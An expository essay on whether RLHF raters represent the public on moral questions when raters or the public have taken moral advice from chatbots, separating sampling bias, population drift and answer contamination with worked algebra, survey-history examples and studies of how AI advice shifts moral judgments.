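# Sampling Bias or a Changed Public: Representing Moral Views After a Society Takes Up AI Advice

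## What does it mean for AI raters to represent a public?

Companies train AI chatbots partly by paying or inviting people, known as raters, to judge the chatbots' answers, and then adjusting the chatbots to give more answers of the kind the raters liked. On moral questions, the raters represent some much larger group that nobody could ask in full. Many raters now use chatbots themselves, which may have influenced some of their moral opinions. If the raters' views have shifted and the wider public's have not, the raters' judgments misrepresent the public. If the whole public has shifted too, those judgments may represent it well, but people can still dispute whether its present views are the right ones to train on.

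Suppose a company shows 1,000 adults a question from a user whose father has dementia. He keeps asking when his wife will be home, and the user wants to know whether to tell him that she died two years ago. Answer A advises the daughter to tell him the truth, gently, each time. Answer B advises her to go along with his belief and comfort him. Of the 1,000 raters, 600 prefer B, and 800 have talked over questions like this with a chatbot before. We call this exposure, which means having received moral advice or argument directly from an AI system in conversation.

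The numbers are invented, but the set-up is close to real practice. OpenAI asked participants to rank four answers to a prompt by their own preference, and used the results to look for places where its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, needed changing. Participants also rated how much they cared about each of six criteria for a good answer, on a scale from −10 to 10.

### From a comparison to a trained model

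The standard training method goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps:

1. Raters rank answers.
2. The company combines the rankings wherever several raters judged the same answers.
3. It uses the combined rankings to build a reward model, a second program that gives any possible answer a score for how well it meets the raters' standard.
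4. It adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly from the comparisons, which leaves it just as dependent on the raters.

A common way to fit a reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised for ranking competitors from paired contests. It assumes that

ln [P(raters prefer B) / P(raters prefer A)] = r(B) − r(A),

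where r is the score. In the dementia case, 600 votes against 400 give B a lead of ln(1.5), or about 0.41. With the votes reversed the lead would be −0.41, and training would push the chatbot towards A. If the company takes a majority vote first, the reward model gets only "B wins", exactly as it would if 990 people had chosen B. Either way the score keeps no record of who the raters were or why they chose as they did. The reward model then goes on to score answers to questions that no rater ever saw, so a lean towards kind untruths could easily spread well beyond dementia.

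The company can't check its raters' answers to the dementia case against a reference book, as it could for a question about the dose of a medicine. The case may still have a right answer (philosophers disagree about that), but the people who disagree about it share no authority that could judge the raters' answers. Companies sometimes test raters against gold labels, which are answers the designers fixed in advance. On a contested moral question, though, a gold label is the designers' opinion, so the test measures agreement with the company. High agreement among the raters doesn't show that they are right either, because they may all have asked the same chatbot.

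A more basic worry is that a rater's click may not express a moral view at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often make up their ratings on the spot, especially about values. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on what was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A better sample of people would not fix this measurement problem.

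### What a sample stands for

Moral questions have no answer key, so a company has to defend its moral training data by pointing to the people who produced it, usually by claiming that they are representative. Survey research has terms for testing that claim. The reference population is the group, at a stated time, whose views the raters should represent. The sampling frame is the list or channel through which the company can reach people, such as an electoral register or the membership of a paid-task website. The sample is the people who answer. For AI training, the frame is often a crowdwork site; *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the typical rater as a crowdsourced worker.

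Errors can come from the sampling frame or from who replies, and it can be hard to tell which is to blame. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* polled more than 10 million people on the presidential election, got 2.4 million replies, and forecast that Alfred Landon would win with 57% of the vote. Franklin Roosevelt won with 62%, so the large sample did not prevent the error. Textbooks usually blame the frame, which relied heavily on lists of car and telephone owners and so favoured the wealthy. *Sample representation in the social sciences* (Zhao, 2020) cites a later analysis that instead blames the huge number of people who never replied.

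"Representative" itself turns out to be a slippery word. In 1979 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller surveyed how writers, scientific and otherwise, used the phrase "representative sample". Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, list the six uses they found:

- unsupported praise for the data
- the absence of any force selecting some people over others
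- a miniature of the population
- a typical or ideal specimen
- coverage of the population's variety
- a placeholder for some sampling method that the author specifies later

The difference between a miniature and coverage matters a good deal when a company recruits raters. If 5% of adults care for a relative with dementia, then 5% of the raters in a miniature are carers. Coverage requires only that some raters be carers, and the company might deliberately recruit far more than 5% to hear from enough of them.

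Random selection stops the person drawing the sample from favouring anyone, but as Zhao stresses, a random draw can still be lopsided by chance, which is why survey teams reweight their results afterwards. Reweighting works only on features that the survey team measured. The PRISM dataset, for example, is a widely used collection of human feedback on chatbots. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) describes its participants as 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries, including census-representative samples from the UK and the US. Those two samples may match the census on age or sex, but they still consist of people who do paid tasks online, and a match on age does not guarantee a match on how often people ask a chatbot for moral advice.

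So a claim of representativeness needs to name a question as well as a population. As a workable definition, a sample represents a named population on a named question to the extent that the spread of its answers, after any weighting, matches the spread that population would give.

The population needs a date too. The survey statistician Leslie Kish required researchers to define a population by content, units, extent and time. *Sampling and weighting of the Austrian Psychiatric Prevalence Survey (APPS)* quotes this rule, along with his advice that "representative sampling" is a term "easier to avoid". For the dementia question, the population might be all adults, counted as individuals, living in the UK, in October 2026. Some AI research defines its population in part, as *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) does by reporting nationally representative samples from five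 countries, 15,000 people in all. The phrase "aligned with human values" doesn't specify a population or a date, so a claim that relies on it can't be checked.

*Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) describes a historical case in which the age of the data mattered. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black applicants the standard price for two-thirds of the standard benefit. They justified this with the 1870 census and other data showing higher death rates among African Americans. Campaigners for anti-discrimination laws replied that the end of slavery had broken the link between past and future, so old death rates could not predict later ones. They also argued that equal treatment was a matter of right, regardless of death rates. Both replies also apply to AI raters. Data that were accurate in 1870 can be wrong by 1884, and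 even accurate, current data can be a bad reason for setting a price.

People's moral answers can change over much shorter periods than that. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the choices across three to five sessions within about two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to the same choice 6–20% of the time, more often when the choice was hard. Some of this is surely due to tiredness or inattention. Individuals can also change their answers in both directions without changing the overall split, so unstable raters alone don't show that the public is changing.

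### Three reasons for asking

Companies don't always want their raters to resemble a public. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, the raters were there to help the researchers apply their own judgment. By Coyne's account, the researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about edge cases, and tended to screen out applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. An unrepresentative pool is not a flaw in such a project, because the target is the researchers' judgment. On Coyne's analysis, a company that claims to be listening to someone else has three possible aims.

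A company may want to learn what the public thinks. Its raters then work like a poll, and the pool should resemble the public. If the public splits 60–40 on a question, the raters should too. The same goes for exposure to AI. If half the public has taken moral advice from chatbots, half the raters should have as well, and a company that screened out chatbot users to keep its data "clean" would make the sample less representative.

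Or it may want evidence about what is right. The raters are then more like a jury, and Coyne argues that expertise or a wide range of experience matters more than matching proportions. The case for asking many people comes from Condorcet's jury theorem: if each judge is right more often than not, and they err independently, the majority is right more often than any one of them. If 101 such judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time.

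This depends largely on the raters' independence, which shared advice reduces. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the general point that shared working conditions can correlate raters' responses and so shrink the effective sample size. The standard formula for the effective number of raters is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between any two raters' errors. With 1,000 raters and a ρ of only 0.05, that comes to about 20. If every rater repeated one chatbot's opinion, the effective number would be one. For a poll, the same influence might not be an error at all, provided the public had absorbed it to the same degree. Advice might also improve the evidence. A chatbot might tell raters how people with dementia tend to react to hearing of a death again and again, and better-informed judges could be worth some loss of independence. Whether the gain in information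 outweighs that loss is an empirical question.

Third, a company might want to give the public a say. Here the raters count because of who they are, whether or not they have special knowledge. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", whose members must be chosen by a random or representative draw and whose decisions the company must treat as more than advice. Real exercises often stop short of this. According to *AI Risk Prioritization*, from the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), 1,000 demographically representative Americans ranked statements about AI safety in 2023, and OpenAI agreed to consider and respond to the outcome, but not to be bound by it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) went further and trained a model on principles that came from public input.

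People don't normally lose their say because they took advice. Citizens can still vote after listening to newspapers and priests. For this purpose, the defect to look for is exclusion, such as a rater pool that leaves out people who avoid chatbots. It is harder to decide whether advice should count differently when it comes from the company that will train on the raters' judgments. That issue is part of the question of when a changed public deserves deference.

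A company can't tell from raters' choices alone whether they answered as poll respondents, jurors or legislators. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale object that paired comparisons give people no way to separate what they personally prefer from what they think is good for the public. Careful wording helps a little. "Would the community find this offensive?" asks raters to report on other people, while "Should the system be able to produce this?" asks them to make a decision.

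In the earlier example, 800 of the 1,000 raters had been exposed to chatbot advice. If such advice does move people towards B, the pool is a bad sample of the country's adults in 2019, before chatbots of this kind were around to advise them. It may be a good sample of today's adults if 80% of them have also had such conversations, but it is a bad one if only 30% have. The company can't tell from the 600 votes for B which is true, because the votes would be the same either way.

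## How does a biased sample of raters differ from a public that has changed?

The 600 votes for answer B could come from unusual raters, or from ordinary members of a public that has changed its mind. Some simple algebra separates the two. Suppose a survey asks whether it is acceptable to go along with the false belief of a person with dementia. Five quantities settle what the raters and the public reply:

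- b, the baseline share, is the percentage of people who would approve had AI given them no moral advice.
- t, the effect of exposure, is the number of percentage points that exposure adds to approval among the people who have had it.
- R is the exposed share of the raters.
- P is the exposed share of the public.
- s is any difference between raters and public that has nothing to do with AI, such as a younger or less religious pool.

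It follows that

raters' approval = b + Rt + s

public's approval = b + Pt

The public's moral views move away from their baseline at rate P, while the raters' views start a distance s from that baseline and move at rate R. Sampling bias is the gap between the raters and the public at the same time t, or (R − P)t + s. Population drift is the distance between the public and its own baseline, or Pt. Adding the two cancels P and leaves Rt + s, the distance between the raters and the public's baseline.

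In an invented example, b is 40%, t is 20 points, R is 90% and s is zero, so 58% of the raters approve. If only 10% of the public has taken moral advice from a chatbot, 42% of the public approves, so the bias is 16 points and the drift is 2. If 85% has taken such advice, 57% approves, so the bias is 1 point and the drift is 17. The raters gave the same answers in both cases, 18 points above the baseline. How those 18 points divide between bias and drift depends entirely on P, which describes people the company never asked.

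The two cases could also be the same country in two years. As the public takes up AI advice, the bias falls from 16 points to 1 without anyone improving the sample. A company that tracked only the gap between its raters and the public would record the drop as progress.

The 20-point effect is made up, but some effect is realistic, since about 44% of participants in *DeliberationBench* (2026) said that talking to a chatbot about US political issues had changed their views. Because t is a net figure, it accounts for people whom the advice pushed the other way. The formula's weakest point is probably that it treats exposure as all or nothing. Suppose 85% of raters and 85% of the public have taken advice, but those raters use chatbots daily and have moved by 30 points, while the exposed members of the public have moved by 20. The raters would be at 65.5% and the public at 57%, a bias of 8.5 points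 even though the exposed share is the same. The formula also leaves out spillover, which is AI's influence on people who never used it themselves.

Raters may also be exposed to AI through their work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the training method, lists among its open questions how repeated labelling shifts a rater's own preferences. Someone who argues with a chatbot about moral questions all day to rate its replies will have had a lot of exposure within a month. A company could therefore choose its raters at random in January and have a biased sample by June. Survey researchers face a similar problem, called panel conditioning, in which repeated surveys change how people answer.

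Errors can also cancel. Suppose the raters in the illustration were also 16 points less approving than the public for reasons unrelated to AI, perhaps because more of them are religious. Their approval would then be 42%, the same as the public's when P is 10%. This match would be a coincidence. If P later rose to 85%, the public's approval would rise to 57%, 15 points above the raters'.

### Four combinations

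Bias and drift can vary independently. The table keeps b at 40%, t at 20 points and s at zero, and varies only who has taken advice.

| Raters exposed | Public exposed | Raters approve | Public approves | Sampling bias | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 42% | 42% | 0 | 2 |
| 90% | 10% | 42% + 16 = 58% | 42% | 16 | 2 |
| 90% | 85% | 58% | 57% | 1 | 17 |
| 10% | 85% | 42% | 57% | −15 | 17 |

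If raters use AI heavily but most of the public avoids it, the sample is biased. This is the familiar complaint about crowdworkers, and "unrepresentative" describes it well. Once the public uses AI as heavily as the raters do, the word no longer fits, even though both groups' moral views are far from what they would have been without AI. If few people in either group have taken AI advice, there is little of either problem.

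The raters in the bottom row have had almost no contact with AI advice, while most of the public has had a good deal. A company might create such a pool with the best intentions by screening out chatbot users, or more cheaply by reusing moral judgments it collected years ago. These raters are within 2 points of the baseline, so they are a good guide to what the public would have thought without AI. But they are 15 points away from what the public thinks now, so shielding them from AI advice has made them unrepresentative.

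Bias and drift can also both be large and shift the result in the same direction. If all the raters and half the public have taken advice, the raters are at 60% and the public is at 50%. Bias and drift then each account for 10 points of the raters' 20-point rise from the original 40%, so neither can be singled out as the problem.

### What better sampling can fix

Suppose a company in the second row of the table learns that 90% of its 1,000 raters have taken AI advice but only 10% of the public has. It can reweight the sample by counting each of the 900 exposed raters as one-ninth of a person and each of the 100 unexposed raters as nine people. 60% of exposed raters and 40% of unexposed raters approve, so the weighted result is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 40 = 42%, which is correct.

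The correction makes the result less precise, because 100 people now account for nine-tenths of it. By Kish's formula, the weighted pool is about as precise as 123 equally weighted raters, and the margin of error grows from about 3 points to about 9. The company would do better to recruit more people who don't use chatbots. It also has to assume that the unexposed people it can reach resemble the unexposed people it can't. Weighting on exposure removes the (R − P)t part of the bias but leaves s unchanged.

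Recruiting more raters through the same channel doesn't correct the bias. With 100,000 raters instead of 1,000, the company would still get 58%, with a margin of error of 0.3 points around the wrong number. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) describes a real case. In early 2021, a survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week on whether American adults had had a first COVID-19 vaccination. By May it overestimated the true figure by 17 percentage points. The polling firm Ipsos surveyed a panel of about 1,000 people it had recruited by post from a list of addresses. Its estimates came much closer, and their margin of error contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

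Bradley and colleagues explain the failure with an exact identity:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here n is the number of people who answered, N is the size of the population, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it. Random selection keeps ρ close to zero. Without it, even a tiny ρ produces a large error, because the square root is so large. In a country of 50 million adults, a ρ of only about 0.0015 is enough to bias the result from 1,000 raters by 16 points. A random sample of about 10 people would have an expected error of about the same size.

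Weighting did not fully correct the vaccine surveys. The Facebook survey's weights covered age, gender and state, but not education or race. The US Census Bureau's online survey did weight on education and race, but still overestimated vaccine uptake by 14 percentage points in May.

A 2024 election poll had a similar problem. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, re-examined a survey of 60,000 Americans whom the organisers had matched to the adult population on features such as gender and race. Before weighting, the survey underestimated Donald Trump's share of the vote in every state, with a typical error of 13 points. The organisers' final weights, which included the election result itself, removed the bias. Chooi also found that a correction available before the vote, based on the same survey's 2016 errors, would have cut the typical error to 5 points.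 This would have worked only because the survey's errors were similar in both elections.

Researchers could measure these errors only because they could compare the estimates with an official count of vaccinations in one case and an election result in the other. No such figure exists for moral questions, such as whether to tell a man with dementia that his wife is dead. A company can still compare its raters with a carefully drawn survey, but it can't check that survey against an official count.

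In the third row of the table, 85% of the public has taken advice. Reweighting by exposure only moves the raters' figure from 58% to 57%. A perfect random sample would also give 57%, and so would asking every adult in the country. The 17 points of drift are in the views the company set out to measure, so better measurement cannot remove them.

If the company weighted its sample to count only unexposed raters, it would get 40% on these numbers, which is the baseline. This wouldn't correct its estimate of today's public, because the result describes a hypothetical public that never took up AI advice. Even as an estimate of that hypothetical public, the result is reliable only if chatbot users would have held the same views as non-users had they never used chatbots, and if friends and newspapers haven't passed the advice on to non-users. Perhaps the baseline is the better target, but the company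 would have to argue for that on other grounds.

A biased pool can't be relied on to track change either. A 5-point rise among the raters may not mean a 5-point rise in the country, because the gap between raters and public can change too. In the vaccine surveys, the errors grew from a few points in January to 17 and 14 points in May, so the surveys exaggerated the rise in vaccination as well as its level.

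### When the answers are not the raters' own

A third possible cause of the same 58% is contamination, where some of the recorded answers aren't the raters' own. In the first row of the table, 42% of raters and 42% of the public approve. Suppose that about 28% of those raters, spread evenly across opinions, don't think about the question and instead submit the answer of a chatbot that always approves. The recorded approval rate is then 0.28 × 100 + 0.72 × 42, or about 58%, even though nobody's opinion has changed and the company picked the right people.

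Reweighting doesn't fix contamination, because changing a pasted answer's weight doesn't make it someone's judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should ask whether responses are preferences at all before asking how to combine them, and a pasted answer is not a preference. The company can remove such answers or make them harder to give. In principle, it could also seat its raters in a room without phones. The figure would then fall back to 42% if the data had been contaminated, but stay at 58% if a chatbot had persuaded the raters last year.

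Researchers don't all draw the line in the same place. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, use "pollution" for three things:

- Participants use AI for part of a task, such as translation or wording.
- Participants hand the whole study to an AI agent.
- Participants behave differently because of what they expect from AI or have experienced with it, even when no AI is involved in the study.

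Handing the whole task to an AI is plainly contamination, and using one only to translate usually isn't. The last category includes what Rilla and colleagues call residual spillover, the after-effects of earlier AI use on how people write and think. A psychologist who wants to study unassisted thinking has good reason to count these after-effects as contamination, but for a company that wants to know what today's public believes, they are part of the answer. A woman who changed her mind about dementia care after a long talk with a chatbot is reporting her own opinion, just as she would be if her sister had changed it.

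A rater who consults a chatbot during the task is hard to classify. If she considers its argument and comes to agree, she has been exposed to AI advice at work, but the answer is hers. If she copies its verdict to save time, the answer is contaminated, though the company sees the same click in both cases. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* raises the possibility that AI help may at some point become part of the baseline for how people respond, and concludes that a study has to specify whose thinking it is trying to measure. If most adults would ask a chatbot before deciding what to tell a confused parent, a rater who does the same may fairly represent what they would decide.

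Estimates of the rate of contamination vary widely. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, June 2026) reports on a survey of 155 researchers who work mostly on language technology, 44% of whom had noticed AI use in the written answers they collected from crowdworkers. Rilla and colleagues logged copying or pasting by 45% of participants in a pilot study, though this is only a rough sign of AI use. After they blocked pasting and added other checks, 4.7% still tried.

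Studies that looked for AI agents disagree more sharply. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. It estimated that agents made up 1% or less of respondents on every platform except Amazon's MTurk, where the figure was 11–16% but the responses looked more like those of old-fashioned bots. Differences in quality between human respondents on different kinds of platform mattered several times more than agents did. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes that two of that study's authors work for Prolific, which recruits participants for such studies, although an outside researcher it consulted called the work rigorous. By contrast, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that 6–41% of respondents failed its tests for AI, depending on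 the platform, against 2.4% of people tested in person.

These figures come from general surveys, so they only loosely indicate the rate among raters. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* places the highest risk in tasks with a lot of text. Choosing between A and B takes a single click, but a rater must first read two long answers, and that reading is tempting to hand to an AI.

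### A public can change without moving its average

So far, drift has meant a change in the share of people who approve. But the average view can also stay the same while people come to disagree less. Suppose people rate a practice from 0 to 100, with half the country at 20 and half at 80. AI advice then pulls everyone halfway towards the middle, to 35 and 65. The average is 50 before and after, so a measure of drift based only on the average would be zero, even though the standard deviation has fallen from 30 to 15.

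Something similar can happen on a yes-or-no question. Suppose 20% of people approve in one region and 60% in another of equal size, and AI advice brings both to 40%. The national figure would stay at 40% even though approval changed in both regions, because t in the formula would be +20 points in one and −20 in the other.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which values converge in this way, on a consensus that is worse for most or all subgroups than their own values. In the example above, a consensus at 50 would leave each half of the country 30 points from where it began. In the model, the values that a developer builds into its system also pull distinct groups towards the centre, even when people hardly influence one another. The result is theoretical, so it shows what could happen under the model's assumptions but not how often it does.

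The evidence that AI use makes people more alike mostly concerns style and ideas. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review studies that found Reddit posts and scientific papers becoming less varied in style. They argue that AI systems pull language, perspective and reasoning towards the norms of English-speaking, better-off people in the Global North. But people can easily start to write like a chatbot without changing their moral views. *Doom Researching* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer that combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant loss of variety. Those studies were about coming up with ideas, so they are a reason to look for a similar loss in moral views, but they give little indication of how large it would be.

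A company could easily mistake such a loss for an improvement in its data, because many companies check their data by measuring how often raters agree. Agreement rises when the public disagrees less, but also when raters all paste answers from the same chatbot. Coyne argues that agreement is the wrong check when raters serve as a poll, because the range of opinion is part of what the company is trying to learn. For the same reason, he would have the reward model learn what percentage of raters chose each answer.

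Averages can also hide differences in how quickly groups take up AI. Suppose two countries of equal size have the same baseline approval of 40% and the same 20-point effect, but 80% of people have taken AI advice in the first and only 10% in the second. Approval is now 56% in the first country and 42% in the second, a 14-point gap between countries that used to agree. Across the two together, 45% of people have taken advice and 49% approve. A pool of raters with the same exposed share of 45% would also give 49%, which matches the combined population but is 7 points too low for the first country and 7 points too high for the second. The same arithmetic applies to young and old people, or to any other groups that adopt AI at different speeds.

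### When "unrepresentative" is the right word

These cases suggest a test of whether a set of raters is unrepresentative. The first step is to specify the population, the date, and the company's purpose in asking. The second is to check whether the raters' views on the question differ from that population's, in spread as well as average. If they don't, the raters are representative, and any remaining objection is to something other than how well they represent that population.

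The raters are at 58% and the country is at 57%. If the company says it is reporting what the country's adults think today, the gap is 1 point and the charge of sampling bias fails. A critic may still think that the public has been badly advised and that the company shouldn't train on people's opinions, but a better sample would not answer that objection. If the company says its data show what people thought before chatbots, the same raters are off by 18 points and the charge succeeds.

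Some raters serve a purpose that doesn't require them to match the public's proportions, such as working like a jury or only applying the company's own rules, so a mismatch doesn't make them a biased sample. But the company can still misdescribe their role. Coyne calls it "misattribution" when a company's public account of its raters doesn't match how it uses them, for instance when it presents them as the voice of the public but makes the decisions itself.

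Whether the shielded raters in the bottom row of the table are unrepresentative depends on what the company wants them for. They are at 42% in a country at 57%. If the company screened out chatbot users to learn what today's public thinks, the screening works against its aim, a fault Coyne calls self-defeat, and the raters are unrepresentative. If it wanted to estimate the baseline, the screening makes sense, and the raters are only 2 points from it. The company would then have to explain why it wants to train a model on views that much of the public no longer holds.

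## How much does AI advice change moral views, and are raters more exposed than the public?

The size of any bias or drift depends largely on the share of raters exposed to AI advice (R), the share of the public exposed to it (P), and how far it moves the views of those exposed (t). Researchers have measured something close to each of these, but none of them exactly. Surveys measure whether people use chatbots, but seldom cover the moral questions people bring to them. Most of the experiments use advice that argues for one side, often from a chatbot that the researchers instructed to argue that way.

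### How many people take moral advice from AI?

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 49% used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Use fell with age, from 66% of adults under 30 to 61% of those aged 30 to 49, 42% of those aged 50 to 64, and 23% of those aged 65 and over. It rose with income, from 41% in the lower tier to 66% in the upper, but hardly differed between Republicans and Democrats.

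The other half of the country may take a while to become users. About seven in ten non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year, and only 21% thought it at least somewhat likely. If all of that 21% started, about 60% of adults would be users.

A March 2026 poll of 2,021 adults by Ipsos (2026), for the research group Epoch AI, found much the same level of use, with half of adults having used an AI service in the past week. About a third of these users had done so on only one day, and 62% said that even on their busiest day they gave it just one or two quick tasks. Using an AI service doesn't always mean talking to one. Only 75% of users had ever typed a question or prompt, and 47% of people who said they had used Google's Gemini had seen its summaries at the top of ordinary search results. According to Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), the group began repeating the poll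 every month in October, which should eventually show how fast P is rising. It also changed some of the wording, so small differences from the March figures may not mean much.

No national poll seems to have asked people whether a chatbot has given them moral advice. The closest figures come from questions about personal matters. In a May 2026 poll by Elon University and the *Washington Post*, reported by Newsday, 27% of Americans took personal, emotional or social queries to chatbots. That category includes entertainment and romantic chat as well as relationship advice. Of those people, 26% had used a chatbot to explore their spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*. That is about 7% of all adults. In a YouGov survey, 13% said they had confided in a chatbot about a problem or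 secret they had told nobody else.

| What people do | Share of US adults | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Read AI summaries in search results | 60% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Use chatbots at all | 49% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Take personal, emotional or social queries to a chatbot | 27% | Newsday |
| Have confided a problem or secret told to nobody else | 13% | YouGov |
| Use chatbots for emotional support | 10% | Gottfried and colleagues |
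| Have explored spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs with one | about 7% | calculated from the Elon poll |

The top row doesn't count as exposure because nobody converses with a search summary, though these summaries are another way for AI answers to reach people who avoid chatbots. The true value of P for moral advice is probably between the 7% and the 49%. Much of this very wide range comes from how moral advice is defined. For example, a manager who asks a chatbot to draft a dismissal letter might get an opinion on whether the dismissal is fair, but she would probably never tell a pollster that she had taken moral advice.

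Company records have the same gap. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 to see what kinds of personal guidance people wanted. About 6% asked for such guidance, according to a University of Michigan article, and the largest topics were health (27%), careers (26%), relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%). The full list in Analytics Vidhya's *How People are Figuring Out Life With Claude* also includes parenting and spirituality, but has no heading for moral questions. A question about whether to move one's mother into a care home could fall under several of these topics. Claude's users may also be unusual, since only 3% of adults in the March Ipsos poll had used it in the past week, compared with 31% for ChatGPT.

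### Are raters more exposed?

The most direct evidence comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which tracks what Americans think about the minds and moral standing of AI systems. In November and December 2024, the survey put the same questions to a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults from Ipsos and other survey firms, and to 1,510 adults from the recruitment site Prolific. The Prolific sample used the site's "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation.

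In the Prolific group, 64% had talked with an AI or a robot, compared with 29% of the national sample. Only 16% of the Prolific group had none of the listed experiences with AI, compared with 48% of the national sample. The Prolific group was also more educated, more liberal and less religious.

After the researchers weighted the Prolific and national samples to the census, the two groups' answers still differed significantly on 82% of the questions. With more than a thousand people in each sample, even fairly small differences can be statistically significant, so the 82% shows how widespread the disagreement was but is little guide to its size. On whether to ban the development of sentient AI, 57% of the Prolific sample supported a ban, compared with 66% of the national sample.

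The researchers tested whether the Prolific users' greater experience with AI explains these gaps. They used Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which splits the gap between two groups' averages into a part that measured traits can account for and a remainder. The traits here included age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI. In the formula for sampling bias, (R − P)t + s, the contribution of AI experience corresponds roughly to the first term and the rest of the gap to s.

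The measured traits explained very little of the difference between the samples. Moral concern for AI averaged 2.94 in the national sample and 2.51 in the Prolific sample, and all the traits together explained 4.3% of that 0.43 gap, or about 0.02. On four of the six measures examined, the traits predicted a gap in the wrong direction. For instance, people who read and watched more about AI tended to show more moral concern for it, so the Prolific users should have been more concerned than the national sample, but they were less concerned.

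Adjusting for these traits would therefore have reduced the bias only a little, and sometimes increased it. On the measure of how much mind people attribute to AI, it would have widened the gap from about 5 points to about 7. Most of the bias came from something the researchers hadn't measured. Perhaps people who choose to do paid studies online differ from other people in ways that standard questionnaires don't cover.

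This comparison is nearly two years old, and there doesn't seem to be a similar one since. It also measures attitudes to AI itself, on which people who use AI may have unusual views. The Prolific sample was off by 9 points on sentient machines, but its error on what to tell a man with dementia could be much smaller, or it could be larger. Prolific is also only a stand-in for the pools that AI companies use, which may include people recruited in other ways. The comparison is still a useful warning that a sample can closely match the census on age and sex, as this one did, and still differ from the public in its views.

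Researchers' experiences with AI-written answers also suggest that crowdworkers use AI a good deal. In the survey of 155 researchers by Velutharambath and colleagues, the 44% who had noticed such answers were 44 of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers. Among those with more than five years' experience, the figure was 60%. These are shares of researchers, so they don't reveal how many workers use AI or how often. The signs were often subjective, such as an AI-like writing style, though nine researchers had heard it from the workers themselves. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted to using AI on open-ended questions. (Nine of the 155 researchers admitted to using it on the survey about AI use.)

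These answers count as contamination rather than exposure, but someone who gives survey questions to a chatbot is likely to use one for other things too. The figures make it more plausible that R is above P, but they don't measure the difference.

### How far does advice move people?

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, ran an experiment in December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release. They asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got arguments on both sides. They then showed each of 1,851 Americans one of these answers and a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, someone can save them by diverting the trolley towards one person. In the harsher version, someone can save them by pushing a stranger off a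 bridge to stop it.

The advice clearly changed judgments in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority. Telling people that the advice came from a chatbot hardly weakened its effect. Eighty percent said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. They can't all be right, because the judgments people said they would have made without it still differed according to the advice they had read. If raters are equally unaware of being influenced, a company can't find out by asking them how much AI has affected them.

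Two features of the design probably make the effect look larger than it is. Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 people who correctly recalled the advice and who had given it, which excluded those who had paid least attention. They also had no group without advice, so their result is the difference between people given opposite advice. The effect of advice in one direction may be only about half as large.

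The result is also hard to apply to drift, because a chatbot that argues for pushing the stranger in half its conversations and against it in the other half may leave the public's average view unchanged. The average drifts only if the advice leans the same way in most conversations.

Later work suggests that a chatbot's advice is about as persuasive as a person's. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found this in two studies with 1,925 people in total, although some decisions, especially those based on negative emotions, were hard to influence. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) compared human and AI advisers in four experiments and found no meaningful difference between them. In dilemmas about sacrificing someone, advice to respect a moral rule changed people's choices, but advice to choose the best outcome had little effect. In everyday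 dilemmas, selfish and altruistic advice both worked. People also revised earlier decisions when the advice contradicted them.

Wolff interprets these findings as people using advice as a shortcut to save effort. This matters because a person's new opinion deserves more respect from others if they weighed an argument than if they deferred to whatever the adviser recommended.

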